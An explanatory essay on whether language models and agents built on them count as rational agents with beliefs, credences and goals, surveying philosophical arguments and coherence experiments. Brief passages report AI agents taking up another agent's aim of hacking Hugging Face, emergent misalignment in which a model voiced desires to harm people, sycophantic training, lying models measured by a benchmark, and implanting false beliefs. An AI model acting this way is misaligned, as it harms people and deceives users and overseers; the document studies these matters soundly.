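# Rational agents and goal-pursuing agents: how the two relate in current AI systems

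## Rationality, goals and the systems in question

In philosophy, an agent is something that acts, and philosophers have mostly explained action by the beliefs, desires and intentions behind it. AI engineers use the word more loosely, for software that pursues an objective with little supervision. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), a paper on the ethics of such software, notes how much the two uses differ. Developers now build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, into products they call agents. People disagree about whether these products are agents in the philosophers' sense, the engineers' sense or both, and many expectations about future AI depend on the answer.

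One example is Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic. When a user types "fix the failing tests", the system might run the test suite, read the error output, search for and read the relevant source files, edit them, and run the tests again to check the result, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. If the tests still fail, the system uses the new output in another attempt.

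Behaviour is goal-directed when it tends to bring about a particular outcome across varied circumstances, adjusting when the circumstances change. To check whether a system is pursuing the goal of getting software tests to pass, an evaluator can rename a file, plant a second bug or withhold a tool, and see whether the tests still end up passing.

Whether the system is rational is a separate question, and passing the tests does little to answer it. The system could conclude in its notes that the bug is in the code that reads dates, then edit the login page and pass the tests by luck, even though the edit does not fit the diagnosis. It could also work out a faultless diagnosis and stop without fixing the bug.

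An old objection holds that software cannot have goals because the goals belong to its human operator. *Math for AI safety* (2026) answers with philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means treating a system as having beliefs and goals when doing so helps to predict it. For example, when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. The paper also cites a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents took up the aim of hacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Another AI agent had supplied that aim, so there was no human operator it could belong to. This reply supports describing AI agents as having goals, but it leaves open whether they are rational.

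### Two senses of "rational"

"Rational" has a thin sense and a richer one, which is part of the difficulty. In the thin sense, which Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) call "deflationary" in *Are Language Models Rational?*, a system is rational if it does what it is supposed to do. They trace this usage to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and it is common throughout his field. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025), for example, repeats the formula that rational agents are those that act to achieve the best expected outcome. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian object that no real machine can meet AI's founding ideal of perfect rationality. They propose "bounded optimality" instead, which is roughly doing as well as a machine's limited computing power allows. This is more realistic, but it is still a standard of performance. A chess program that finds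 the best moves meets it, whether the program searches ahead or looks the moves up in an enormous table.

The richer sense, which Hofweber and colleagues call "representational", concerns the internal states that produce the behaviour. People evaluate one another this way when they ask whether a belief has good support, whether an intention makes sense given the person's beliefs and desires, and whether the action came from those states in the proper way. In this sense, a norm of rationality is a requirement on how a system's beliefs, preferences, intentions and actions fit together. The simplest such norm is not to believe a contradiction.

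Any AI system that works properly is rational in the thin sense, so the interesting dispute is whether AI systems are also rational in the representational sense. The answer affects how people can predict what these systems do. Hofweber and colleagues observe that people predict one another by assuming that beliefs and desires are coherent and guide action. If a system's intelligent behaviour came from a mechanism without beliefs or desires, that method of prediction would lose its basis.

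A system can be arational, irrational or rational. A toaster is arational because the norms of rationality do not apply to it, so it cannot break them. A person who believes both that Paris is in France and that Paris is not in France is irrational, because the norms apply and the person breaks them. A system is rational when the norms apply and it meets them. Because the norms still apply to people who break them, "rational agent" is best kept for anything whose beliefs, preferences and choices are subject to norms of rationality, however badly it meets them. An ideally rational agent also meets them all. Coherence is narrower than rationality because it covers only the norms that relate a system's states to each other, whatever those states are about. A man whose beliefs are perfectly consistent is therefore coherent even if he believes that the moon is made of cheese.

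Irrational behaviour is easy to confuse with non-rational behaviour in practice. When a language model gives contradictory answers to the same question, it may be irrational, or the contradiction may be no more a failure of rationality than a disagreement between two books in a library. *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI* (2026) compares this choice to one that social scientists have long faced when interpreting strange behaviour in other cultures. It recommends their pragmatic approach to deciding when to call behaviour irrational and when a non-rational explanation is better.

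### Four cases

If being subject to norms of rationality and steering towards an outcome are separate properties, some things should have one without the other.

| Case | Do norms of rationality apply? | Does it steer towards an outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Yes: it holds a room near a set temperature |
| Imagined reasoner that only forms beliefs | Yes | No |
| Adult human | Yes | Yes |
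| Stone | No | No |

Hardly anyone disputes that a human is an agent and a stone is not. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) contrast a grain of sand drifting in a current with a sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place on a reef to anchor. The two may follow similar paths, but only the larva uses outside information and its own resources to reach a destination.

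Both of the thermostat's cells are open to challenge. Chai and Railton treat agency as a matter of degree along seven dimensions: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. A motion-sensitive light switch, which resembles a thermostat, has very little of any of them, while a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room has more. Someone who thinks steering requires more than a fixed response to a stimulus may therefore deny that a thermostat steers. Someone who fully adopts the intentional stance, however, could credit the thermostat with a belief about the temperature and a desire to change it, and then the norms would seem to apply.

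The reasoner matters most because, if one is possible, a system can be subject to norms of rationality without having goals in the world. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that part of what makes a state a belief is that it combines with desire to cause action. On that view, a mind without desires would have no beliefs either, so the reasoner's row would be empty. A defender can answer that a belief need only be ready to guide action if a desire arises. The "No" in the last column is also open to doubt. Chai and Railton regard inquiry as a form of agency, and a reasoner that chose which question to take up next would be steering at least its own thinking. The closest existing systems are programs that only predict or classify, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins. Researchers do not typically call these programs agents, though whether they have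 beliefs is a separate question.

### What a language model does

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Software first cuts the input text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words (about four tokens to every three words). The model then outputs a probability for each token that could come next, written P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁), which means the probability of token n given all the tokens before it.

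In Goldstein's example, a model given the string "long explanations of AI are" might assign a probability of 0.4 to "dull", 0.3 to "fascinating" and 0.3 to "irrelevant". A separate rule then picks the next token. Greedy selection takes the most likely token, so it picks "dull" every time. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so it picks "dull" about four times in ten. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the more likely tokens. The software adds the chosen token to the string and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete.

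The weights come from training, which has two main stages. In the first, pre-training, developers run the model over a huge body of text and code, often trillions of words. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely. This produces a pre-trained or "base" model, which continues documents. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) shows a base model completing a story about Linda, who wants a job reference from David, who secretly wants the same job. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what each character believes and wants, as well as follow the rules of grammar.

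Post-training turns this text-completer into an assistant. Developers format text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust the model's weights so that the Assistant's replies better meet their standards. They use sample answers and human rankings of alternative replies, and for the most advanced models they add a stage that trains the model to write out its reasoning before answering. The model still computes probabilities over tokens, but these no longer simply reflect how internet text tends to continue.

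A language model's training objective alone cannot settle whether the model reasons or wants anything. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) uses the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model can do neither because it only predicts tokens. This inference overlooks post-training and mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full account of what the system does. Natural selection shaped brains for reproduction, for example, but brains do many other things. Rejecting the inference does not show that models do reason or want things. Evidence on that question has to come from studying the trained models.

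A language model agent is a language model run in a loop with tools and memory, so that its outputs act on the world. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop in Codex, a coding agent from OpenAI:

1. A program around the model, the "harness", puts together a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools.
2. The model generates text from that prompt.
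3. If the text asks for a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder, the harness runs the tool and appends the result to the prompt.
4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user.

A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The model only produces text, and the harness acts on that text, including any work on files. Codex resends the whole history with each request to the model, so this growing record holds the task's progress while the model's weights stay the same.

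### Which thing is the agent?

Someone might attribute beliefs or goals to any of several parts of such a system, and whether the system counts as rational can depend on which part they choose.

The weights are the obvious candidate for the agent, and perhaps the weakest. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports three objections from the philosopher David Chalmers: a model is an abstract function that need never run on any machine, it does not change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single description of its character fits. The hardware is not a much better candidate, because a single conversation may pass through servers in New York, Texas and California while each chip handles many conversations at once.

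The last objection applies less to the post-trained model, since post-training narrows the range of behaviour. Marks and colleagues hold that it refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine what users see. "Emergent misalignment" is evidence for this. After researchers trained a model to write insecure code, it also expressed desires to harm people in settings unrelated to programming, so the change extended beyond coding and persisted across conversations. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant is the only source of agency. On one view, the underlying model has its own aims and uses the Assistant as a mask. On another, the model is like a simulation engine that has no aims of its own, and the Assistant is a person inside the simulation.

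Another candidate is the context agent, which, if it exists at all, exists within a single conversation or run. Goldstein separates it from the agent of the model and notes that it disappears when its context does. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers favours a similar candidate, a "quasi-agent" bound to a thread of conversation. He holds that it survives even if the provider switches models partway through, whereas Beckmann and Butlin would count a new individual after the switch.

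The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that any lasting individual is present. As Keeling and Street (2026) summarise his view, the character in a conversation is a projection in the user's mind. His reason is that little besides the transcript connects one step of processing to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply with a calculation for Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards. To predict the token after position 101, the model draws on 64,000 links to its earlier processing (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions), each carrying 128 numbers. This is far more than the transcript explicitly contains. The calculation does not settle the dispute, because Birch could answer that software can recompute all of those numbers from the transcript and the weights.

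Finally, the agent might be the whole system: model, harness, tools and stored memory. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) supports this view with simulated characters whose memories are plain-English text files recording what they have observed and what they want. If those files guide behaviour as beliefs and desires do, they belong to the system and are not stored in the weights. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) adds that two agents can share a persona but build up different memories, and that an agent may keep its history when its underlying model changes.

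*The Artificial Self* argues that there are many coherent ways to draw the boundary. The choice affects what counts as evidence. If a model gives contradictory answers in two separate conversations, that is evidence against the coherence of the model, but not necessarily of either context agent, just as two people can disagree without either being irrational. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), which proposes testing AI systems against the axioms of economic choice, suggests assigning the model one role for each batch of questions, because it is unclear whether answers given in different roles should agree.

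### From rational agents to goals

Arguments that connect rationality with goals come mostly from decision theory, the formal study of choice. A credence is the strength of a belief in a proposition, given as a number from 0 to 1. A preference is a ranking of one option above another. The expected utility of an option is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the bettor, that together guarantee a loss. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the trader, that is certain to leave the trader worse off.

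Under the AI textbook definition, a rational agent acts for the best expected outcome, so it has goals. The representational sense does not require goals, so someone could show that a language model is subject to norms of belief and choice, and even that it meets them, without showing that it is trying to bring anything about. Even if the system did have an aim, its coherence would not reveal what that aim was. Andrews stresses that coherence does not restrict which objective fits a system's choices, and that the objective could be terrible. Many forecasts about advanced AI nevertheless assume that more capable systems will be more rational, that rational systems have preferences, and that a system with preferences will work to make the world match them. The inference from "this system is a rational agent" to "this system will pursue goals in the world" needs examining.

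## When norms of rational belief apply to a language model

Whether norms of belief apply to a language model depends on how its developers trained it, according to Hofweber and colleagues. They argue in four steps:

1. A belief is a representation whose standard of correctness is truth, so a false belief is defective simply because it is false.
2. The internal states of a pre-trained model answer only to the training text. They succeed if they help to predict it, true or not, so they are not beliefs and the model is arational.
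3. Further training for truthfulness can make truth part of the standard for a model's states, and those states can then be beliefs.
4. Beliefs ought to be coherent, so norms of coherence apply to a model that has them.

Hofweber and colleagues reject a shorter argument that language models have beliefs. According to this argument, ChatGPT can name the capital of France, so it seems to know what the capital is, and knowing something requires believing it. They object that people can also learn from things that know nothing. Tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife, but the snow has no beliefs about it.

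On the account of Hofweber and colleagues, belief differs from imagination in that a false belief is a mistake. Someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant makes no mistake, but someone who falsely believes it does, even if the belief brings useful confidence in the kitchen. Hofweber and colleagues grant that a pre-trained model's states may represent the world, perhaps in detail, but deny that those states have to be true to be correct. If a simpler, false picture of the world predicted the training text better, that picture would be the right one for the model to have.

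Developers can change this in several ways. If the people who rate a model's answers during post-training reward truthful ones, training selects internal states partly because they contribute to truthfulness. A camera could have a similar effect by making a model's states respond to its surroundings, and so could training text that developers chose because it was true. Text that merely happened to be true would not be enough, because the standard for a state depends on what the state is for.

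When a model's beliefs are judged by whether they are true, they should be logically coherent, because two contradictory beliefs cannot both be true. This argument does not apply to a pre-trained model, which is judged by how faithfully it captures the patterns in internet text. That text often contradicts itself, so a faithful model may contradict itself too.

### From answers to credences

Beliefs also come in strengths, and the coherence norms for these are the laws of probability. A credence of .7 in rain, for example, requires a credence of .3 in no rain. A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, however, and a token is not something anyone can believe. Hofweber and colleagues bridge the gap with the question "Is it the case that p?" and the probabilities of the model's possible replies. They define its credence in p as

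cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

where as(p) is the total probability of all replies that assent, such as "yes" or "sure", and ds(p) is the total for all replies that dissent. Suppose a model gives .60 to assenting replies, .20 to dissenting ones and .20 to everything else, such as a refusal to discuss the topic. Its credence is .60 / (.60 + .20) = .75. Leaving the other replies out of the sum keeps evasion from counting as doubt. A rougher version counts only "yes" and "no".

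The definition allows a model's credences to violate the laws of probability. A researcher measures its credences in p and not-p with separate questions, and the formula doesn't require the two to add up to 1, so a model might have a credence of .6 in both.

The philosopher James Joyce's 1998 accuracy argument explains what would be wrong with having a credence of .6 in both p and not-p. It requires a measure of distance from the truth, usually the Brier score. This is the sum of the squared differences between each proposition's credence and its truth value (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. If p is true, the two .6 credences are off by .4 and .6, which gives a score of .16 + .36 = .52. If p is false, the errors swap and the score is still .52. Credences of .5 in both p and not-p score .25 + .25 = .50 in either case.

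The incoherent pair is therefore further from the truth whether p is true or false. Joyce proved that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is closer to the truth in every possible case. A coherent pair such as .7 and .3 has no such alternative, because any change that improved its score if p is true would worsen it if p is false. The argument favours coherence only for something that ought to be accurate, so it depends on the earlier steps about truth.

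An older argument for the same conclusion uses bets. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives the example of an agent with credences of .6 and .5 in two outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. The agent should therefore be willing to pay .60 for a ticket that pays 1 if the first outcome happens, and .50 for a ticket that pays 1 if the second does. If it buys both, it spends 1.10 and gets back 1 whichever outcome happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities avoids every Dutch book exactly when it is coherent, and Andrews proposes using this theorem to test language models.

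Bets are an awkward way to learn what a model believes. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that a model cannot receive the winnings, and that it is unclear whether it would care about them. The accuracy argument avoids this difficulty because it does not require the believer to want anything.

### Truth, approval and prediction

Human raters reward answers that they believe or like, which need not be true. Herrmann and Levinstein describe such training as making models better at telling users what they want to hear. If so, the standard for a model's states may be approval, which a flattering falsehood would meet. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge the worry and compare it to an old puzzle about people, whose senses may connect them only to how the world appears. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because raters can repeatedly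 reward the same pleasing error, whereas appearances do not usually change to suit the observer's wishes. Training on mathematics or programming problems is less exposed to the objection, because a program rather than a human rater can check the answers.

A different challenge to the claim that pre-trained models have no beliefs is that tracking the truth may be a good way to predict text, as Herrmann and Levinstein argue. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein give the example that the next word in a physics textbook is easier to predict with some internal grasp of physics. So, on their view, training for prediction can select for states that track the world.

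Hofweber and colleagues reply that truth does not become a state's standard merely by being useful for something else. But the same reasoning could also imply that truth is not the standard for human beliefs, since natural selection favoured true beliefs only as a means to survival and reproduction. They admit that it is unclear exactly what makes truth a state's standard. Until someone settles that, the distinction between pre-trained and fine-tuned models is the least secure part of their argument.

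In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) found that larger pre-trained models updated their credences more coherently. They tested models with up to 14 billion weights. Bayes' theorem gives the amount by which new evidence should change a credence. For example, if a speaker mentions liking social observers, the odds that their favourite author is Jane Austen rather than Shakespeare should rise by an amount that depends on how much likelier an Austen reader is to make that remark. Imran and colleagues calculated the correct shift from each model's own probabilities and compared it with the actual shift. Their coherence score had a correlation of .906 with the logarithm of the number of weights, but every model still moved its odds too little.

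Hofweber and colleagues can accept this result, because on their view the models conform to a norm that does not apply to them, much as an accurate copy of a consistent book is consistent. This means that coherent output alone is not enough to show that a model has beliefs.

### What a state must do to count as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose a test that depends more on what a state does than on what it is for. It has four standards, which a state can meet to varying degrees. A belief-like state should be accurate about matters on which the model ought to have true beliefs. It should be coherent across logical combinations of sentences and across different wordings of the same claim. It should be uniform, so that the same method of reading it works for claims about cities and claims about numbers. Finally, the model should use it to produce its output.

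Researchers look for a model's beliefs with a probe, a small separate program that takes in the model's internal activity and outputs whether the model represents a sentence as true. High accuracy isn't enough to show that a probe has found beliefs. Azaria and Mitchell built probes that were highly accurate on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, roughly what guessing would achieve. The probes had detected a property that coincided with truth in the original sentences. Coherence isn't enough either, because "most Westerners believe this" can be nearly as consistent a property of sentences as "this is true".

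Use is the hardest standard to test, and critics object that a next-word predictor's states do not guide action as beliefs do. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest testing for use by changing the state directly. In their example, a researcher shifts the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, then asks what to take outside in the rain. If the model now recommends a newspaper, it was using the representation as a belief.

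Researchers can also ask, without examining a model's internals, whether attributing beliefs to it helps predict what it does. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, inferred a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and checked whether it predicted the model's responses to new prompts. They found that it did so well enough in highly capable models to make "belief" a useful description, and that predictability generally rose with capability. This kind of evidence matters most to interpretationists, who hold that a system has beliefs if attributing them best explains its behaviour. It matters less to Hofweber and colleagues, who also require that truth be the standard for the underlying state.

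### Lies and other gaps between belief and answer

The yes-or-no measure of credence captures only what Hofweber and colleagues call revealed belief. A model that had learned to lie could give "no" a probability of .95 while believing p, and its measured credence in p would be near zero. Hofweber and colleagues accept this limit and say it is unclear whether anyone can make sense of a model's beliefs apart from the text it produces.

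Even when a model is honest, the probability it gives an answer may not match its confidence in that answer. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) note in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that a model can express 80% confidence that an album is Beyoncé's latest in two ways. It can give the album's title a probability of .8, or it can name the album with near certainty and add "I am 80% sure of it". A model that does the second would look fully confident to anyone who read only the probability of the title. Nobody knows which of the two expresses a given model's real confidence, and post-training may change which one does.

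*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests for lying by collecting a model's beliefs separately from its assertions. It treats answers that stay consistent across related questions as beliefs, then compares them with what the model asserts elsewhere. Larger models passed the consistency checks more often. The method still relies on answers, so it would miss a model that told the same lie across all the related questions.

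Reading the model's internal states avoids that problem. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) used probes on 12 models to estimate their credences in statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, and in one statement given another. Exact coherence was rare, but sets of related credences typically needed only a small adjustment to become coherent, with medians between .015 and .062 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that coherence may come from the probes, which were trained on examples that the researchers had labelled.

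The probe readings predicted behaviour. Dies and colleagues counted a belief as less stable if it tended to lose support when combined with other claims that the model did not reject. When they challenged models in conversation, the less stable beliefs shifted more on average in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject, even among beliefs that had started out equally strong. This is evidence that the probes detect something relevant to a model's behaviour, as the standard of use requires.

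### How well models meet the norms

When a model trained for truthfulness contradicts itself, it may be breaking a norm of rationality, or it may be reproducing contradictions in its pre-training text, which its developers also trained it to do. Hofweber and colleagues suggested separating these explanations by training a model on text whose consistency the researchers control.

In an early attempt to test a language model against norms of rational belief, Hase and colleagues generated a corpus of 204 million tokens about a partly invented world with 100,000 facts. It contained ten sentences about each fact, at least six of them correct. Some facts made others more likely; for example, a person's education affected their likely occupation. The team trained a small model with 83 million weights on this text and compared its probabilities with those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner that had seen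 the same sentences.

The model memorised more than 90% of the facts but was poor at relating them. Its probabilities for a sentence and its negation should have added up to 1 but were off by .22 on average. Across four such checks, the average errors ranged from .21 to .40. Not all of these errors strictly violate probability theory, because the checks for "and" and "or" assume that the two sentences are independent.

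Hase and colleagues then edited the model's weights to insert new facts. One edit changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied. Given this change, the ideal reasoner switched her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not. The results below cover all the edits that should have changed the answer to a second, dependent question.

| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
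|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on the edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| Correct answers on the dependent fact | 97% | 1% |
| Average error in the probability of the dependent fact | .34 | .59 |

Hofweber and colleagues read this work as a sign that norms of rationality have some effect on models, because the model's probabilities seemed to track the inconsistency of its training text. The published numbers give little support to that reading. The sentences containing "and", "or" and "not" all had correct labels in the corpus, yet the model mishandled them. The team also tried only one mixture of true and false sentences, so they could not tell whether more inconsistent text produces a more inconsistent model. Finally, the model had only pre-training and was therefore arational by Hofweber and colleagues' own argument, so its mistakes provide little evidence about a model to which the norms apply.

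*Believe It or Not* (2025) reports much better results from two of the three methods it tested for implanting 24 false facts in language models. Stating the fact in the prompt, or training the model further on synthetic documents, produced beliefs that carried over to related questions, and models acted on them in practical tasks unless the falsehood was egregious. Direct editing of a model's internal mechanisms again failed to carry over to related questions. The 1% result in the earlier experiment therefore seems to be due in good part to the editing method.

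*Latent Coherence* (Potash 2026) tested seven recent models on the law of total probability. Suppose a model gives a probability of .7 that a news source is careful, .9 that its report is true if it is careful, and .4 that it is true if it is careless. Its probability that the report is true should then be .7 × .9 + .3 × .4 = .75. Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation, so that no model could adjust one answer to fit another. On average, GPT-6.1 Sol's answer differed from the value implied by its other answers by 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9.

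Other models did worse, especially on claims that chained several facts together. In every model, larger inconsistencies came with larger errors about the true probability. This correlation is partly arithmetic, since two answers that disagree cannot both be right, but it makes incoherence a useful warning sign when nobody knows the correct answer.

### Learning within a conversation

The norms so far concern beliefs held at one time, but Bayesians add that a rational agent should revise its credences by Bayes' theorem when evidence arrives. Hofweber and colleagues cannot find anything that counts as evidence for a language model, so they deny that this norm applies to language models yet. People get evidence by observing the world and by hearing from others. When developers retrain a model or edit its weights, they may change its beliefs, but the model is not responding to a reason.

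Goldstein and Levinstein are more willing to speak of models changing their minds. They discuss the philosopher Grace Helton's view that a state is a belief only if its holder can revise it in the face of strong counter-evidence. They argue that models can revise their states, even though their weights stay fixed after training, because they learn within a conversation. A model that sees a few worked examples in its prompt adapts its later answers to them. Goldstein and Levinstein count this as a change of belief even though it disappears when the conversation ends, much as people forget things.

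Their position has become easier to defend as developers have given models tools. When a coding agent runs a test and the harness adds the error report to the prompt, the report functions much as an observation does for a person. Filbry and colleagues tested how well models handle new evidence, using invented classes of protein so that no model could recall the answers. Models generally violated Bayes' theorem when they answered without reasoning first. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact credences in the simpler problems and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. When they could run code, they came close to the correct credences even on problems that have no exact formula.

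A failure to update would be less clearly irrational. Herrmann and Levinstein note that philosophers disagree about whether any norm governs belief over time, even for people. Some hold that a person should plan to follow Bayes' theorem but is not irrational for failing to carry out the plan.

### When strange output is irrational

A contradictory answer is irrational only if it expresses contradictory beliefs. Potash's results suggest one way to tell such cases from the ones that *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI* would explain in non-rational terms. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average inconsistency, but they behaved differently when Potash reworded the questions. GLM's errors mostly scattered around zero from one wording to the next, so sensitivity to phrasing explains them better than a confused opinion does. Gemini's errors were more persistent across wordings. An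 inconsistency that persists through every rewording is more likely to be irrational, because it seems to be part of how the model represents the matter.

Hase and colleagues raise two other possibilities. A model might simulate the many authors of its training text, in which case two of its answers could contradict each other because they come from different simulated authors. Or it might be more like a database, in which case the people who filled it would be at fault for the contradiction. Hase and colleagues doubt that either picture fully fits a model trained for truthfulness, but they do not think anyone knows how much effect such training has.

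Philosophers disagree about whether a severely incoherent model is irrational. Hofweber and colleagues hold that a model whose states ought to be true is irrational whenever those states conflict, no matter how severely. Herrmann and Levinstein hold that a state needs some coherence to count as a belief, so a model with thoroughly chaotic answers would have no beliefs that could be irrational. The second view fits ordinary practice better, because people call a friend irrational for persisting in one contradiction but look for another kind of explanation when everything the friend says is incoherent.

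### Belief without goals

The four-step argument in Hofweber and colleagues' paper does not mention desire. Hofweber and colleagues write of internal states acquiring the "goal" of being truthful, but their argument needs only a standard by which those states succeed or fail. A heart that pumps badly, for example, is defective even though hearts have no desires.

Norms of coherence do not require a system to act on the world. A system with a credence of .5 in p and .5 in not-p satisfies them, and they give it no reason to find out which is true. When Filbry and colleagues moved from updating beliefs to choosing experiments, the ideal reasoner in their comparison also needed a measure of each experiment's value.

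The research organisation LawZero is trying to build Scientist AI, a system centred on a Predictor that estimates how probable statements are and does not pursue goals. According to Potash, the training penalises the Predictor for probabilities that are inconsistent with one another. If the design works, norms of rational belief would apply to the Predictor about as clearly as they apply to anything, even though it would have no preferences about what happens in the world.

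The main philosophical obstacle is still Goldstein's view that a mind without desires would have no beliefs either. Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker making a similar point. One reply is that a belief need only be ready to guide action, and language models illustrate this. A model can use the same information about train times to plan a journey, write a timetable or set a quiz, depending on what the user requests. It doesn't need an aim of its own beforehand, because the user's instruction supplies one.

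## Whether language models have desires and intentions

A user who asks a language model to plan a train journey gives it an aim, but this does not show that the model wants or intends anything. The distinction matters because norms of practical rationality, which concern choice and action, do not apply to beliefs alone. The best known requires people to intend the means to their ends. Someone who believes that a door opens only with a key, and leaves the key on its hook, breaks this norm only if they intend to go through the door. A system that had beliefs but no ends could therefore never break it.

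### The means-end norm

The philosopher John Broome calls this norm the Instrumental Requirement, and Núñez (2020), in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, sets out its exact form. Rationality requires of an agent that, if at time t the agent

1. intends an end, e,
2. believes that, if a means m were not so, e would not be so because of that, and
3. believes that, if the agent did not then intend m, m would not be so because of that,

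then the agent intends m at t.

The third condition covers means that will come about anyway. In Broome's example, you intend to fly to Venice tomorrow and believe you must wake at six to do it. If your neighbour's donkey wakes you at six every morning, you need not intend to wake then. The condition also matters for a person's own actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a dentist who believes removing a tooth will unavoidably cause pain. She need not intend the pain to be rational, but she would be irrational if she did not intend to use her instruments.

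The norm would apply to a coding agent in the same way. Suppose the agent intends the tests to pass, believes they will pass only if it edits the code that reads dates, and believes it will edit that code only if it intends to. If it does not intend to edit the code, it is means-end incoherent.

It could resolve the incoherence by intending the edit, giving up on the tests or changing its mind about the cause of the bug. Many philosophers think the norm forbids only the combination of states and does not favour any one way of resolving it. Otherwise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes that this requires killing a rival would be required to intend the killing. On this "wide-scope" reading, the norm does not require anyone to persist with a goal, so an agent that drops its goal at the first obstacle can be as coherent as one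 that does whatever the goal requires.

Intentions also have to fit one another, though philosophers disagree about how closely. In a case from Michael Bratman, a video-game player has a gun in each hand and two targets. Hitting either target ends the game, so the player cannot hit both, but shooting at both improves the odds of hitting one. Some philosophers see nothing irrational in intending to hit each. Núñez proposes a norm they could accept, that one should not intend a second end if one believes that intending it would itself defeat the first. A coding agent could work on two alternative repairs at once, knowing that only one can go into the finished program, without violating this norm.

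Niko Kolodny doubts that people have any reason to be coherent just for the sake of coherence. On his account, to call people irrational is to point out what they already believe they have reason to do. Other philosophers have suggested that a tendency to take the means to an end is part of what makes a state an intention. If they are right, a system that regularly takes the means to some end gives evidence that it has that end.

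### Two theories of desire

Interpretationists such as Dennett and Donald Davidson hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them best explains its behaviour. Robert Stalnaker defined each state in terms of the other, in a passage that Goldstein and Levinstein quote. On his account, a system desires an outcome if it tends to act in ways that would produce that outcome if its beliefs were true. It believes a claim if it tends to act in ways that would fulfil its desires if that claim and its other beliefs were true.

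Belief and desire are each defined in terms of the other, so a single action reveals little about either. An agent that edits the date code may want the tests to pass and believe that the bug is there. It may instead want to please a user who has blamed that file, and believe that the bug is somewhere else. An interpreter can tell these explanations apart only by watching the agent in varied circumstances, such as after the user has left. Under interpretationism, a machine must therefore behave in a complex and organised way across many situations to have beliefs and desires, but it doesn't need any particular internal workings.

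Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that to believe that p, a system needs an internal state that represents p and has the right effects on its other states and its behaviour. A desire would need a state that represents the end and helps to select the means. Fodor also required a system to be able to recombine the parts of its thoughts, so that anything able to think that Ann trusts Bob could also think that Bob trusts Ann. A machine whose behaviour looked purposeful could satisfy an interpretationist but not a representationalist if the wrong kind of mechanism produced that behaviour.

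Some versions of representationalism include features of human psychology. One requires that evidence against a belief put the believer in an unpleasant state, a condition language models are unlikely to meet. Shevlin (2026) argues in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* that whether a theory should include such requirements depends on what it is meant to explain. Light-sensitive cells work differently in vertebrate and insect eyes, so a theory of vertebrate vision would exclude insects, while a theory of animal vision would have to cover both. Likewise, a theory of belief and desire in intelligent systems generally could be broader than a theory of human belief and desire.

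### Goldstein and Levinstein's case

Goldstein and Levinstein first argue that language models have internal states that represent the world, and they test this against several theories of representation. Such states should, for example, carry information about the world, affect what the model does, and have a structure that mirrors what they represent. One of their main examples is a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. By probing the model's internal activity, the researchers could tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Othello has four possible first moves, and the model did equally well on games that began with one the researchers had left out of its training.

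Memorising games would not explain that success. But the researchers had trained the model to produce legal moves, and the experiment gives no sign that it wanted to win. Goldstein and Levinstein think that the evidence for representation is strong, but that beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act.

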